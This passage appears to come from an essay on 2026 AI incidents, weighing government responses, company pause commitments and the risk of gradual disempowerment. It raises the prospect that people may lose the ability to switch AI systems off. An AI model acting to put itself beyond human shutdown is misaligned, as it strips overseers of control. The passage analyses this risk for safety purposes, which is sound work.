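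Governments did less. On 29 September six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and courts can't enforce it. New York finalised its RAISE Act, a law on advanced AI, before the July attack, and it takes effect in January 2027. A European Union law that took effect on 27 July postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

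These repairs were fairly quick, though the September incident came only about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run. Competition could also make future pauses harder. In February Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

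We can learn little about gradual disempowerment from the incidents, because they were sudden and had identifiable victims. When voters slowly lose influence, there is no single event, like a break-in, for anyone to report. The companies could also still switch off their systems, but people might no longer be able to do that by the end of a gradual process. There have been too few incidents to estimate a repair rate, and we only know about the ones that someone discovered.

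Quick repairs may do some harm. Christiano warned, much as Manheim did, that if people become good at stopping small failures, they may never experience a medium-sized failure that persuades them to adopt a more expensive solution.
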